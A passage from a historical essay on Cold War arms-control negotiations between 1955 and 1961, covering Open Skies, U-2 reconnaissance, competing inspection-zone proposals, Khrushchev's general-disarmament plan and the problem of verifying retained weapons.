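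Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, gave his answer within hours, at the buffet after the session. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records it as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would only help the two intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had, and that it would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to increase. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and his wartime ally, that Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. The comparison did not help Eisenhower's case, since Zhukov would have wanted the photographs to choose targets.

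Khrushchev was right that the flights would have gathered intelligence, but they could also have given both sides useful warning of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs three days of visible preparation at each bomber base, and the other side photographs each base once a week on a day the attacker cannot predict. The chance of catching the preparations at any one base is three in seven, or 43 per cent. If the attacker has to prepare ten bases, and the flights over each follow a separate schedule, the chance of missing the preparations at all ten is (4/7)¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a large bomber attack would have been hard to prepare in secret with these flights in place.

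The same flights could not have found a bomb hidden in a cellar. Over lunch the day before the speech, Eisenhower had told Zhukov that no inspector could find 500 atomic bombs if the United States wanted to hide them, but that nobody could hide airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories. Two countries that stayed armed could largely avoid the problem of hidden stockpiles by watching these instead, since a hidden bomb still needs an aircraft or missile to carry it.

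Some Americans thought the plan was too dangerous for their own side. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance over the United States, all dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment. Dulles answered that the scheme might need relatively few aircraft.

### Whether the Americans expected a refusal

There are good reasons to suspect that Open Skies was a propaganda exercise. The Quantico panel had met to find ways of exploiting Communist weaknesses, and Eisenhower's staff kept the plan secret until he could announce it to maximum effect. At the lunch with Zhukov, Eisenhower asked whether inspection of large installations would be politically possible in the Soviet Union, but did not mention aircraft. Zhukov agreed in principle. McDonnell suspects that Eisenhower was manoeuvring the Soviets into rejecting an idea they had just welcomed, though he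 concedes that Eisenhower never explained himself.

The proposal also drew attention away from the United States' embarrassing opposition to a ban on using nuclear weapons. Dulles told the National Security Council that his delegation had kept the Soviet demand to ban nuclear weapons out of the conference's final instructions "without public notice", and that the United States now had time to prepare public opinion for its position.

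In private, however, the same officials treated Open Skies as a serious offer. Dulles urged the council not to follow it up "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He proposed sending Moscow a detailed note and waiting at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting. Stassen said his staff were already drafting such a note. Eisenhower told the council that Khrushchev had complained at Geneva about people who made proposals only to have them turned down. Eisenhower said he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and told him, "Take me up on my proposal."

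Eisenhower also told the council that at the buffet Khrushchev had called the plan "primarily a propaganda move." Bohlen recorded nearly the opposite in his note of the conversation, writing that Khrushchev was convinced of the president's sincerity but objected to the plan itself. Bohlen wrote within about a day and Eisenhower spoke a week later, so Bohlen's version is probably closer to what Khrushchev said.

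The Americans expected to gain however Moscow replied. They would get the photographs if the Soviet Union accepted, and a refusal would make it look like the obstacle to peace. McDonnell concludes that Eisenhower was sincere and would have regarded acceptance as a triumph. The council's minutes support this, but they do not show whether anyone thought acceptance likely.

McDonnell blames the failure partly on Eisenhower's wish for a quick public success, which he thinks undermined the chance of a lasting agreement. The later exchanges cast doubt on this. Bulganin criticised the plan in a speech to the Supreme Soviet on 4 August. The Americans submitted a written outline to the UN subcommittee on 30 August, without surprise or drama, and Bulganin rejected that too on 19 September. The unequal value of the photographs to the two sides is enough to explain both responses.

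The two sides' positions on aerial inspection were therefore the reverse of those Evangelista found in the deadlock over the May proposal. This time the Americans wanted an agreement and the Soviet government preferred to do without one.

### Ports, railway junctions and airfields

At the buffet, Khrushchev asked Eisenhower to accept instead the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which called for control posts on the ground. Eisenhower replied that he would accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev would accept his. According to Eisenhower, Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out".

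The two plans would have warned of different kinds of attack. Eisenhower complained that watching ports and airports would need too many inspectors. Khrushchev answered that the inspection posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of a country's forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were thinking mainly about land warfare and large bodies of men. They had reason to, since Germany had invaded them in 1941 with about three million soldiers, who had needed railways and roads to reach the border. The Americans feared bombers flying over the Arctic, which inspectors at railway junctions would not see.

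Posts also revealed much less than aircraft did. An inspector at a railway junction sees passing trains, while an aircraft photographs everything along its route, including places the host has never mentioned.

The two plans could have worked together, and the United States came to propose combining them. In July 1955 Eisenhower suggested to the council that he might accept some of the Soviet inspection ideas, and in October he wrote to Bulganin that he would agree to the posts if Moscow agreed to the flights. In December the UN General Assembly asked states to give priority to both plans.

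The Soviet Union then became more open to aerial photography but sought to delay the ground posts at airfields, the sites that interested the Americans most. In November 1956 Moscow said it would consider aerial photography in Europe, in a strip reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two blocs. This would have covered all of Germany but only the western edge of the Soviet Union. *The Disarmament Consensus* (1960), an article in an American journal, notes that Soviet negotiators would admit inspectors to airfields later than the West wanted, and only after agreement on a broad programme of further disarmament.

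### The U-2

By then the United States was photographing the Soviet interior without permission. In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, Eisenhower had approved development of the U-2, a spy plane that could fly at about 21 kilometres, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. It first flew in August 1955. So when he proposed Open Skies, Eisenhower knew that he might soon get some of the photographs even if Khrushchev refused.

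The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. American officials had hoped that Soviet radar would not track the plane, but it did, and Moscow protested within a week. The Soviet government said little publicly about the flights, probably because it would have had to admit that it could not stop them.

The U.S. Air Force had believed the Soviet Union was quickly building a large fleet of long-range bombers. Photographs of bases in the western Soviet Union that July showed none of the new jet bombers the Air Force feared most. In August 1957 a U-2 photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

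These findings suggest another reason why Khrushchev refused Open Skies, though he could hardly have admitted it. The Soviet Union had fewer bombers than the Americans thought, and it benefited from their mistake as long as they could not check. Agreed flights would have exposed this weakness within months, and American officials could have discussed the results in public, which they could not do with intelligence from the U-2.

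The U-2 was a poor substitute for Open Skies in other ways. Each flight broke international law and risked a crisis, so Eisenhower approved them sparingly and stopped them for sixteen months after a Soviet protest in March 1958. In almost four years, pilots made only about two dozen deep flights over Soviet territory, enough to count bombers at a base but far too few to give regular warning of an attack. Eisenhower could not show the photographs to Congress or the public to calm their fears of Soviet strength. The Soviet Union got no photographs of American bases and no assurance that a lone high-flying aircraft was unarmed.

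Unilateral monitoring changed what the United States needed from a treaty. American officials could now correct their worst errors about Soviet forces without Moscow's permission, although they could not admit this while negotiating.

### Competing zones in London, 1957

The UN subcommittee met in London from March to September 1957. Stassen represented the United States and Valerian Zorin the Soviet Union. Both sides now said they wanted a limited first agreement, and both accepted that it should include some aerial inspection.

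On 30 April the Soviet delegation proposed two zones for aerial photography. One was in Europe, and the other paired eastern Siberia with Alaska and the United States west of the 90th meridian, which runs close to the Mississippi. Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, told Zorin that neither zone was acceptable as it stood. The second covered 77 per cent of the United States, including nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases, but only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union, in a less developed region with relatively few forces. He wanted the European zone moved east and north, which would have put more Soviet territory inside it.

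The areas Moscow offered were almost equal, although these percentages sound very unfair. The Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres and the United States, with Alaska, about 9.4 million, so 32 per cent of Soviet territory and 77 per cent of American territory each came to about 7.2 million square kilometres.

Stassen replied that a fair zone should include similar areas on each side, similar percentages of each side's territory, and sites of comparable importance. A zone limited to the United States and the Soviet Union could not meet the first two conditions together, because the Soviet Union was more than twice the size of the United States. Including Canada brought the American side to about 19 million square kilometres, which allowed a zone to nearly meet both conditions. This helps to explain why American proposals included Canada. No such formula could settle the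 third condition, because the two sides did not agree on which sites mattered.

### Stassen's memorandum and the allies

Stassen gave Zorin the memorandum on 31 May. It covered much more than zones, and some of its terms show how far American policy had moved since Baruch. Stassen wrote that he did not want inspection so heavy that it amounted to "management control" of the two countries' atomic economies. He thought fairly simple checks would be enough at the places that made, used or stored new fissile material.

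He proposed leaving most older stocks alone. Once production for weapons had stopped, states would move agreed amounts of fissile material from weapons to peaceful use under inspection. He offered to have the United States contribute 53 per cent of the combined American and Soviet transfer, and the Soviet Union 47 per cent. No state would have to prove how much it had left. According to *The Disarmament Consensus*, Western governments now wanted a system that would detect a cheat who was gaining a major advantage early enough for others to respond, whereas Baruch had demanded one that would catch every violation.

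Stassen also rejected a Soviet proposal to cut armaments by 15 per cent, because he did not know how many weapons Moscow had and so could not tell how large the cut would be. He suggested instead that each side list specific weapons and put them in depots under international guard. Inspectors would then only have to count the weapons that arrived, and would not need to know how many each side had kept.

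On nuclear tests, he told Zorin that intelligence monitoring by individual states was not a satisfactory way to carry out an international agreement. The United States was flying U-2s over the Soviet Union at the time, but his point was sound, because a state that catches a violation by spying may be unable to prove it without revealing how it knows.

Stassen had not cleared the memorandum with America's allies, who reacted angrily. Macmillan, now prime minister, complained to Eisenhower. Britain was in the middle of its first series of hydrogen-bomb tests, and an early halt to testing and production would have left it with a very small arsenal. France had not yet built a bomb and would have had to renounce nuclear weapons, as Stassen's terms required of every signatory without them. West Germany feared that an inspection zone along the border between the blocs would imply that the country's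 division was permanent. Eisenhower and Dulles called Stassen back to Washington and rebuked him, and Dulles sent a career diplomat to London to keep watch on him. At the end of July Dulles flew there himself and took charge of the proposals on zones.

Including third countries made the negotiations harder. Stassen had written that the zones would need the consent of the states inside them, which gave each of those states a way to delay the agreement. The Americans spent much of the summer negotiating with their own side while Zorin waited.

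### The package of 29 August

The United States, Britain, France and Canada presented their joint proposal on 29 August 1957. The table compares it with the earlier positions.

| Subject | Soviet proposals, March–April | Stassen's memorandum, 31 May | Western package, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet armed forces | 2.5 million each, then 1 to 1.5 million | 2.5 million, then 2.1 million, then no lower than 1.7 million | The same three levels, with the later cuts dependent on political progress |
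| Nuclear tests | A temporary halt | A 10-month halt, if Moscow accepts an end to production for weapons | A 12-month halt, and 12 more if work on inspecting production goes well |
| Fissile material for weapons | Production ends in a second stage, in 1959 | Production ends about April 1959, once inspectors are in place | Production ends once inspectors are in place |
| Use of nuclear weapons | A complete ban | Allowed against nuclear attack, or an attack that a state cannot otherwise repel | Allowed in self-defence |
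| Aerial inspection | Eastern Siberia and the western United States; a European zone | Zones of similar size, share and importance | All of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, or an Arctic zone; Europe to follow |

"Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament," the Western working paper of August 1957, stated that its provisions were inseparable. The Soviet Union wanted a halt in nuclear tests, but to get it under this plan, it would also have had to accept an end to fissile material production and the inspectors that came with it. Many of the provisions could have stood alone as partial measures, but linking them made them almost as hard to agree on as a comprehensive scheme.

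The West had a serious reason for the linkage. Stopping tests was popular around the world and needed relatively little inspection. If the Soviet Union got it separately, Western governments would lose their best means of persuading it to accept inspectors at its atomic plants, which could go on making material for bombs.

Linkage also makes failure more likely. If a package has six parts and each has an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, the whole package has only a 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, chance. In practice the parts are not independent, and a package can succeed where single measures fail if each side gains something it values more than what it gives up. But to gain what it wanted from this package, the Soviet Union would have had to accept more foreign inspection, which it had resisted for eleven years.

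Zorin rejected the package the day it arrived, two days after attacking the Western position in a long statement. According to *The Disarmament Consensus*, he had expressed interest in June and July in Western wording that would restrict the use of nuclear weapons, but he did not accept the final version. The subcommittee adjourned on 6 September and never met again.

In November the Soviet Union said it would no longer take part in the Disarmament Commission or its subcommittee as they then stood, because the West had a large majority in both. It wanted a commission of all UN members. The General Assembly endorsed the Western package and enlarged the commission to 25 states, but the Soviet Union refused to attend.

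The exit coincided with Soviet successes in rocketry. Moscow announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile on 26 August, the day before Zorin's statement, and launched the first satellite on 4 October. The terms of the package were enough to make a refusal likely even without new military confidence, though the missile may have affected when and how Soviet leaders refused. Bloomfield and colleagues considered a general rule that Moscow was more interested in arms control when it saw no military breakthrough ahead, but declined to adopt it because too many other influences were changing at the same time.

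### The surprise-attack conference, November to December 1958

Eisenhower suggested in January 1958 that experts study the technical side of disarmament, and in July Khrushchev, now also premier, proposed a conference on preventing surprise attack. That summer, scientists from both blocs agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, which gave some hope that experts could make progress where diplomats had failed.

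American preparations were rushed. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, led an interdepartmental group that studied the problem. In *Letter From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, he warned James Killian, the president's science adviser, that the task was very complex and the time very short, and added that his group was making no recommendations about the US position. Bowie, Kistiakowsky and colleagues, writing for a panel of science advisers that was also short of time, told Killian in *Letter From the President's Science Advisory Committee Panel on Surprise Attack* that they had been unable to consider some technical and military problems carefully.

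The conference opened in Geneva on 10 November. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy sent delegations on one side, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania on the other. The experts were to report to their governments and had no power to conclude an agreement.

The delegations never agreed on an agenda. The Western experts wanted to list first the weapons a state could use for a surprise attack, mainly missiles, long-range bombers and ground forces. They would then examine how to observe each kind and estimate how much warning an inspection system could give. They refused to discuss reducing or moving forces, which they considered a political matter.

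The Soviet delegation, led by a deputy foreign minister, thought inspection was useless or worse unless states also reduced the danger of war. It proposed 28 ground posts in the Warsaw Pact countries and 54 on Western allied territory, with aerial photography of the strip in Europe that Moscow had first suggested in 1956. It also proposed that states cut their foreign forces in Europe by a third and keep nuclear weapons out of both German states. The Western experts had no authority to negotiate on any of this. The conference broke off on 18 December without agreed conclusions, and the governments never reconvened it.

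Even with a shared agenda, the experts would have faced a difficult technical problem. The bombers in the earlier example needed three days of visible preparation. If missile crews need six hours, a weekly photograph has less than a 4 per cent chance of catching them at any one site, and only about a 30 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. To restore the earlier odds, inspectors would have to watch the sites almost continuously, probably from the ground. In 1955 Eisenhower could plausibly claim that inspection aircraft would make a large surprise attack very difficult, but by 1958 missiles were about to make that claim much weaker.

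Continuous observation could itself make a surprise attack easier. The economist Thomas Schelling argued at about this time that the best protection against such an attack was a retaliatory force that the attacker could not destroy. Inspectors who knew the location of every missile could assure their government that none was about to be fired, but they could also give it the information it needed to destroy them all in a first strike.

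## General and complete disarmament, 1959–1960

On 18 September 1959, nine months after the surprise-attack conference broke up, Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. He was making the first visit by a Soviet leader to the United States. Negotiators had spent most of the previous four years on partial measures, but Khrushchev returned to a comprehensive plan. It was broader than Baruch's because it would have eliminated tanks, warships and general staffs as well as nuclear weapons. States would have kept only police or militia with small arms.

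Western governments had tried to pre-empt Khrushchev's proposals. On 17 September the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, told the Assembly that inspection was still the key to any agreement, and Selwyn Lloyd, by now British Foreign Secretary, presented a three-stage disarmament plan. According to *The Old Songs*, a sceptical article in Time magazine, the attempt failed because nobody had foreseen "just how fantastic" Khrushchev's proposals would be.

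Khrushchev blamed fourteen years of failure largely on arguments about control. Under partial disarmament, he said, states can still attack one another with the weapons they keep, so no state will reveal how it has organised its defences. Once nobody has weapons, states "will have nothing to conceal from one another", and inspectors can go wherever they like. He was claiming that complete disarmament would be easier to verify than a limited cut. American officials had concluded the opposite in 1955.

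### Four years to abolish every army

The United Nations' *Declaration of the Soviet Government on general and complete disarmament* (1959) sets out the plan in 17 pages. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, explained its three stages to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on 9 October. His speech is in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1959).

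In the first stage, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would each cut their forces to 1.7 million, and Britain and France to 650,000. The Soviet Union had about 3.6 million people in uniform, by its own later figures, and the United States about 2.5 million. The Soviet cut would therefore have been more than twice as large as the American one. In the second stage, all states would disband their remaining forces and close their bases abroad.

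Under Khrushchev's plan, states would destroy their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military aircraft only in the third and last stage. In that stage they would also close their war ministries and end military research, training and budgets. In 1946 Gromyko had wanted states to destroy their atomic bombs first, within three months. Khrushchev's order would have left the great powers with nuclear weapons but no armies at the start of the third stage. According to the United Nations record, one delegate complained about this order in the First Committee. He also saw no use in approving the plan in principle before states had agreed how to check it.

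An international control organ with members from every state would supervise the process. Its powers would grow as states disarmed, but the declaration did not list them for each stage. Kuznetsov told the committee that it was too early to discuss all the details. The organ would have "free access to all objects of control" only when disarmament was complete, and could then photograph any country from the air. Full inspection would therefore have begun up to four years after the first cuts, when states were supposed to have finished disarming.

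The timetable was also rigid. No state could suspend the programme or attach new conditions to it, so the stages would have advanced whether or not the inspectors were satisfied. Suspected violations would have gone to the Security Council or the General Assembly. The Soviet position on the veto had softened since Gromyko's time. *The Disarmament Consensus* notes that in their proposals for general disarmament, Soviet negotiators claimed no veto over the control organ's daily work, though they kept it for action against violators.

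Khrushchev's claim that disarmed states have nothing to hide is circular, because it is true only of states that have obeyed the treaty. The hidden-stockpile problem would remain. A government that had kept fifty bombs would have good reason to obstruct inspectors, and its neighbours would have only police forces with which to make it cooperate.

Civilian reactors raise another difficulty. The Soviet government wrote in the declaration that inspectors checking for diversion of fissile material would need access to so many plants that they would exercise "a sort of foreign trusteeship" over a large part of a country's economy. It gave this as a reason why control could not work in an armed world. But the reactors would still be running after disarmament, and inspectors would have to visit just as many of them.

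Khrushchev avoided one fault of the Western package of 1957 by not tying a nuclear test ban to the larger programme. He told the Assembly that the ban was ready for agreement and should not wait. If the West would not accept general disarmament, he was also prepared to discuss partial measures, including a nuclear-free zone in central Europe and a non-aggression pact between the two alliances.

### The British and Western alternatives

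Press' *British Plan* (1959), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, summarises Lloyd's three-stage plan. In March 1960 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy replaced it with a joint plan. The table compares both plans with Khrushchev's.

| | Soviet plan, 18 September 1959 | British plan, 17 September 1959 | Western plan, 16 March 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Four years | None | None |
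| First stage | Cut forces to 1.7 million (United States, Soviet Union, China) and 650,000 (Britain, France) | End nuclear tests; set ceilings on the great powers' forces; hand agreed weapons to a control agency | Set up a disarmament organisation; report forces and weapons; limit American and Soviet forces to 2.5 million each |
| Second stage | Disband all remaining forces; close foreign bases | Cut forces further; stop making fissile material for weapons; start moving stocks to peaceful use | Limit the two to 2.1 million each; stop making fissile material for weapons; move agreed stocks to peaceful use |
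| Third stage | Destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military aircraft | Ban and eliminate weapons of mass destruction; cut forces to the level needed for internal security | Stop making weapons of mass destruction and reduce stocks; cut forces to the level needed for internal security and UN duties |
| Inspection | Grows with each stage; free access only at the end | Effective control at each stage | Verification of each measure, including force levels |

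Lloyd and Khrushchev described almost the same outcome, in which states would have no nuclear weapons and only enough troops or police to keep order at home, but they disagreed about how to get there. Lloyd gave no dates because he wanted each step to depend on the development of international control, so his plan could have delayed the hardest measures indefinitely.

The joint Western plan was more cautious than Lloyd's. Its first ceiling of 2.5 million was about the number of people the United States already had in uniform. In January 1960 Khrushchev had announced that he would reduce Soviet forces to about 2.4 million whatever other countries did, so the first stage would not have required either side to make troop cuts it had not already planned. It would, however, have required the Soviet Union to report its forces and weapons to an international organisation. Soviet negotiators had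 some grounds for calling this control without disarmament.

### The weapons that states keep

All three plans raise the question of whether inspectors should only watch a state destroy weapons or also count the weapons it still has. The two sides argued about this for the rest of the negotiations. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the destruction but not count what remained. Kuznetsov told the First Committee that without genuine disarmament, control would turn into military intelligence and undermine the security of states.

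In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a study of when inspection makes agreements possible, Coe and Vaynman cite a fuller version of the Soviet objection from a 1990 work by Kokeyev and Androsov. It describes a "contradiction" between giving inspectors access to military sites and the fear that, until disarmament was complete, others might use what they learned "to the detriment of national security". This wording seems to be a later summary of the 1959 declaration, but it is a fair one, because in the declaration the Soviet government opposed letting inspectors collect data on armaments while states remained armed.

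Western negotiators answered that watching a state destroy weapons could not show that it had disarmed unless someone also counted what remained. For example, two states might each declare 1,000 missiles and agree to destroy them in three stages, while one hides another 500. Both could then destroy everything they had promised to, and inspectors who saw only the destruction would not know that one state still had 500 missiles.

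| | Honest state | Cheating state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After each destroys 300 | 700 | 1,200 | 1.7 to 1 |
| After each destroys 400 more | 300 | 800 | 2.7 to 1 |
| After each destroys the last 300 | 0 | 500 | Only the cheat is armed |

At every stage, the inspectors would truthfully report that both states had complied, even if one was cheating. The cheating state's advantage would grow as the honest state disarmed, so the need to count the remaining weapons would grow too. The Soviet plan would have allowed inspectors to look freely only when it was too late for the honest state to stop disarming.

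The Soviet objection was just as sound, because counting 700 missiles would also reveal where to strike them. American officials understood this trade-off between transparency and security, which had helped to defeat Open Skies. According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1951 CIA estimate described limiting American disclosures and forcing Soviet ones as "largely contradictory" aims. In 1963, analysts working for the US disarmament agency concluded that the Soviets worried about inspection mainly because it would reveal targets.

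The Soviet Union probably also had a weakness to hide. By the end of 1960 it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire, although Khrushchev boasted of producing them in large numbers and many Americans believed him. Inspectors who counted Soviet missiles would have revealed that the United States was far ahead, but inspectors who only watched missiles being destroyed would have learned much less.

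The United States probably would not have welcomed Soviet inspectors at its own missile sites either. Coe and Vaynman find that it sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. They quote an American official involved in a 1964 proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, who said that counting each other's weapons by inspection was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". The 1964 plan was different, but the American military also had secrets to protect in 1960.

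In the early 1960s the American lawyer Louis Sohn suggested a way to divide the risk. Each state would split its territory into regions and declare how many weapons it had in each. At each stage of disarmament, the other side would choose a few regions for inspectors to search completely. A state that had given up a fifth of its weapons might open a fifth of its territory, which comes close to the Soviet principle that inspection should keep pace with disarmament.

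If a state had ten regions and had hidden weapons in three of them, a search of two regions chosen at random would have a 53 per cent chance of finding some (1 − 7/10 × 6/9), provided the inspectors missed nothing. A state that put everything in one region would face only a 20 per cent risk of detection. The method therefore works best against large-scale cheating. Inspectors would also have to prevent the state from moving weapons out of a region once the other side had chosen it. The US government took up the idea in 1962, but the Soviet Union did not accept it.

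### The Ten-Nation Committee

The General Assembly did not choose between the British and Soviet plans. During the debate on 2 November, one delegate praised the draft resolution for leaving detailed study to a new committee of ten states (United Nations, 1959). All 82 members sponsored the final text, which became resolution 1378 on 20 November. They called general and complete disarmament the most important question facing the world, much as Eisenhower and Khrushchev had in a joint communiqué in September. They hoped that states would soon agree on measures "under effective international control". Both sides could vote for this phrase because it left open what inspectors could see.

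The four great powers had agreed to set up the Ten-Nation Committee before Khrushchev's speech. NATO's *Recent developments in the field of disarmament* (1959) describes it as their plan for resuming the talks. The five Western members were the states that wrote the March plan, and the five Eastern members were the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union had left the earlier UN talks in 1957, complaining that it was always outnumbered, so the equal numbers were a Western concession.

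The committee met in Geneva from 15 March 1960. The Soviet delegate, Zorin, wanted it to write a treaty based on Khrushchev's plan. He complained that the Western plan set no dates and put off the abolition of nuclear weapons to a vague last stage. The American delegate, Frederick Eaton, wanted to start with measures that states could carry out and verify soon, and asked how inspectors would check the forces that remained after each Soviet stage. In April each side presented a list of general principles, but the two lists repeated the same disagreement. The committee adjourned on 29 April until after a summit in Paris, where the heads of government might have given it new instructions.

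Two days later a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The US government claimed the plane was a weather aircraft that had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody, and Eisenhower accepted responsibility for the flight. In Paris on 16 May Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed before the leaders had discussed disarmament.

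The incident gave Soviet diplomats a vivid example for their claim that Americans used inspection as a cover for espionage, even though the U-2 flight was not part of any inspection agreement. It also ended the small chance that the leaders would break the deadlock in Geneva, where the committee had spent six weeks on the question of retained weapons without progress before Powers took off.

The Soviet government published a revised plan on 2 June, five days before the committee reconvened. According to Press' *Three-Stage Programme* (1960), the government was ready to conclude an agreement "forthwith, without loss of time". The new plan changed the order of disarmament. States would destroy all missiles, bombers, warships and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, and close their foreign bases. They would abolish the nuclear weapons themselves in the second stage and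 the remaining armies in the third. The plan also described the inspectors' duties at each stage in much more detail than in 1959.

This adopted an idea from the French delegate, Jules Moch, who had urged the committee to begin with delivery vehicles. One advantage, which Eisenhower had pointed out in 1955, was that bombers are much harder to hide than bombs. But inspectors who watched only the destruction of declared bombers and missiles could not confirm that states had kept no others.

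The new sequence was also very unfavourable to the West. The 1959 plan had oddly left nuclear weapons to the end, and Khrushchev corrected this by having the main American advantage eliminated first. The United States would have given up its bombers and overseas bases within about eighteen months, well before the Soviet army disbanded.

Eaton flew to Washington in June for new instructions, and his delegation told the others that a revised American plan was on its way. On 27 June, before he could present it, Zorin announced that the Soviet Union was leaving, saying that the West did not want disarmament. All five Eastern delegations walked out, and the Polish chairman closed the meeting. Eaton submitted his plan the same day to the five Western delegations that remained. The plan used the Soviet phrase "general and complete disarmament" in its title but still required inspectors to verify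 the forces that states kept. Zorin's refusal to wait for it suggests that by then Moscow preferred a public break to further bargaining.

### Propaganda and troop cuts

In 1965, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that no one could confidently determine Soviet motives from speeches and proposals. A government that feared nuclear war might want disarmament to reduce the danger, but it might equally offer disarmament to improve relations with the West, without intending to admit inspectors. Bloomfield and colleagues had no access to the Soviet leaders' private discussions. Some records of these have since become public, including a note that Khrushchev sent on 8 December 1959 to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

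Khrushchev (1959), in *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by a million or a million and a half people over one to two years, without waiting for other countries. He argued that a huge army was wasteful now that nuclear missiles could defend the country, and that the money and workers would do more good in the economy while rival states exhausted themselves by keeping large armies. He also expected the cut to win sympathy abroad, especially among "honest people" who suspected that Soviet disarmament proposals were a trick because the Soviet army never seemed to shrink.

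His remarks on the General Assembly proposal mostly concern its effect. He was pleased that even hostile governments could not simply reject it, and he wanted to keep the initiative "for several years". He expected little from the Ten-Nation Committee, where he thought the proposals would get lost in speeches and drafting. The unilateral cut was partly a way to avoid losing momentum there. The note does not discuss the terms on which he might admit inspectors.

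The Presidium approved the idea, and in January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops. He had already cut nearly two million between 1955 and early 1958, according to *This Day In History*, a popular history series. Economic motives were prominent throughout. Time's *With Epaulets Off* reports that the army was the largest pool of labour left in the country, and that the seven-year economic plan had created a serious shortage of workers. It also reports that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, wrote in *Pravda* about a possible shift to a territorial system, in which civilians would train near their homes. Khrushchev had suggested this in his December note, so the note was a guide to actual policy and not just speculation.

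These cuts are the best evidence that Khrushchev was partly serious. If he had only wanted applause, he would not have discharged thousands of career officers, who had good reason to resent it. But the cuts are weak evidence that he wanted the treaty he had proposed. He could manage with a smaller army because he had nuclear missiles, which the treaty would also have abolished. Less than three months after he proposed to the General Assembly that all countries disband their armies within four years, he told the Presidium that the Soviet Union "cannot remain without an army right now" and did not want to.

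The note does not rule out that Khrushchev wanted an agreement in the longer term. He might have accepted abolition if the United States had done so, but thought this too unlikely to plan for. Still, the note shows that when he considered what the Soviet Union should do next, he thought about a cheaper army and a better reputation, not about how to make the General Assembly plan acceptable to the West. He most likely was sincere about the troop cuts and the wish for lower tension, and used the four-year plan mainly to advertise them.

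Even the troop cuts depended on good relations. *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, a post on Real Time 1960s, a blog that retells the news of the period, reports that Khrushchev suspended them on 8 July 1961, citing the Western military build-up during the Berlin crisis. Because the cuts were unilateral, they had needed no inspectors or negotiation, but he could also stop them whenever he liked.

In September 1961 Zorin and the American negotiator John McCloy agreed on eight principles for future talks, including disarmament in stages, each under international control. They agreed only after McCloy removed a clause that would have let inspectors verify the forces and weapons states retained. In letters exchanged the same day, each restated his government's position on the clause.

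## Why comprehensive schemes failed while limited agreements passed

Soviet and American negotiators never settled the disagreement that Zorin and McCloy put on record in September 1961, but their governments signed the partial test ban in 1963. By the end of 1987 they had also limited their missile launchers and agreed to scrap a whole category of missiles. A good explanation of why the comprehensive schemes failed should also account for how the same two rivals reached these agreements.

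### Four explanations

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, in *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962), argued that both governments made proposals largely for propaganda. Each plan had wide popular appeal but contained a "joker", a term the other side could not accept. When the other side refused, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament. Baruch's demand to end the veto on punishment and Gromyko's three-month deadline for destroying American bombs both fit this description.

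Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely control arms mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. In their account, one state will not disarm without inspecting its rival, and the rival refuses inspection because it would reveal military secrets. Their argument does not depend on anyone having been insincere.

A third explanation is that the Soviet Union and the United States had different military strengths. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, the Soviet Union usually lagged in military technology, so it often called for bans on weapons it did not yet have. If all countries had weapons of the same quality, the Soviet Union's size would let it field the larger army. The United States often led in technology and preferred to freeze the existing balance. Therefore, whatever the order of disarmament, one country would have had to give up its main advantage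 first.

Finally, one or both governments may have preferred to keep arming. Evangelista concluded that Washington did in 1955, and the evidence on Stalin suggests that Moscow did in 1946. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the technical problems of verification matter only once both sides are open to a deal. Even a willing government may hold back, because an adversary that sees it is eager can demand political concessions in return.

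These explanations overlap, since a government that wants to keep its weapons has reason to include terms the other side is sure to reject. But each implies that different agreements should have succeeded. If proposals were made only for show, none should have become treaties. If inspection was the obstacle, states should have agreed where they could do without inspectors or where inspectors would see little of value. If inequality was the obstacle, the two sides should have agreed only once they were roughly equal. If governments preferred to arm, they should have agreed only to limit weapons they did not want, or only after something had changed their minds.

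### How closely states must watch each other

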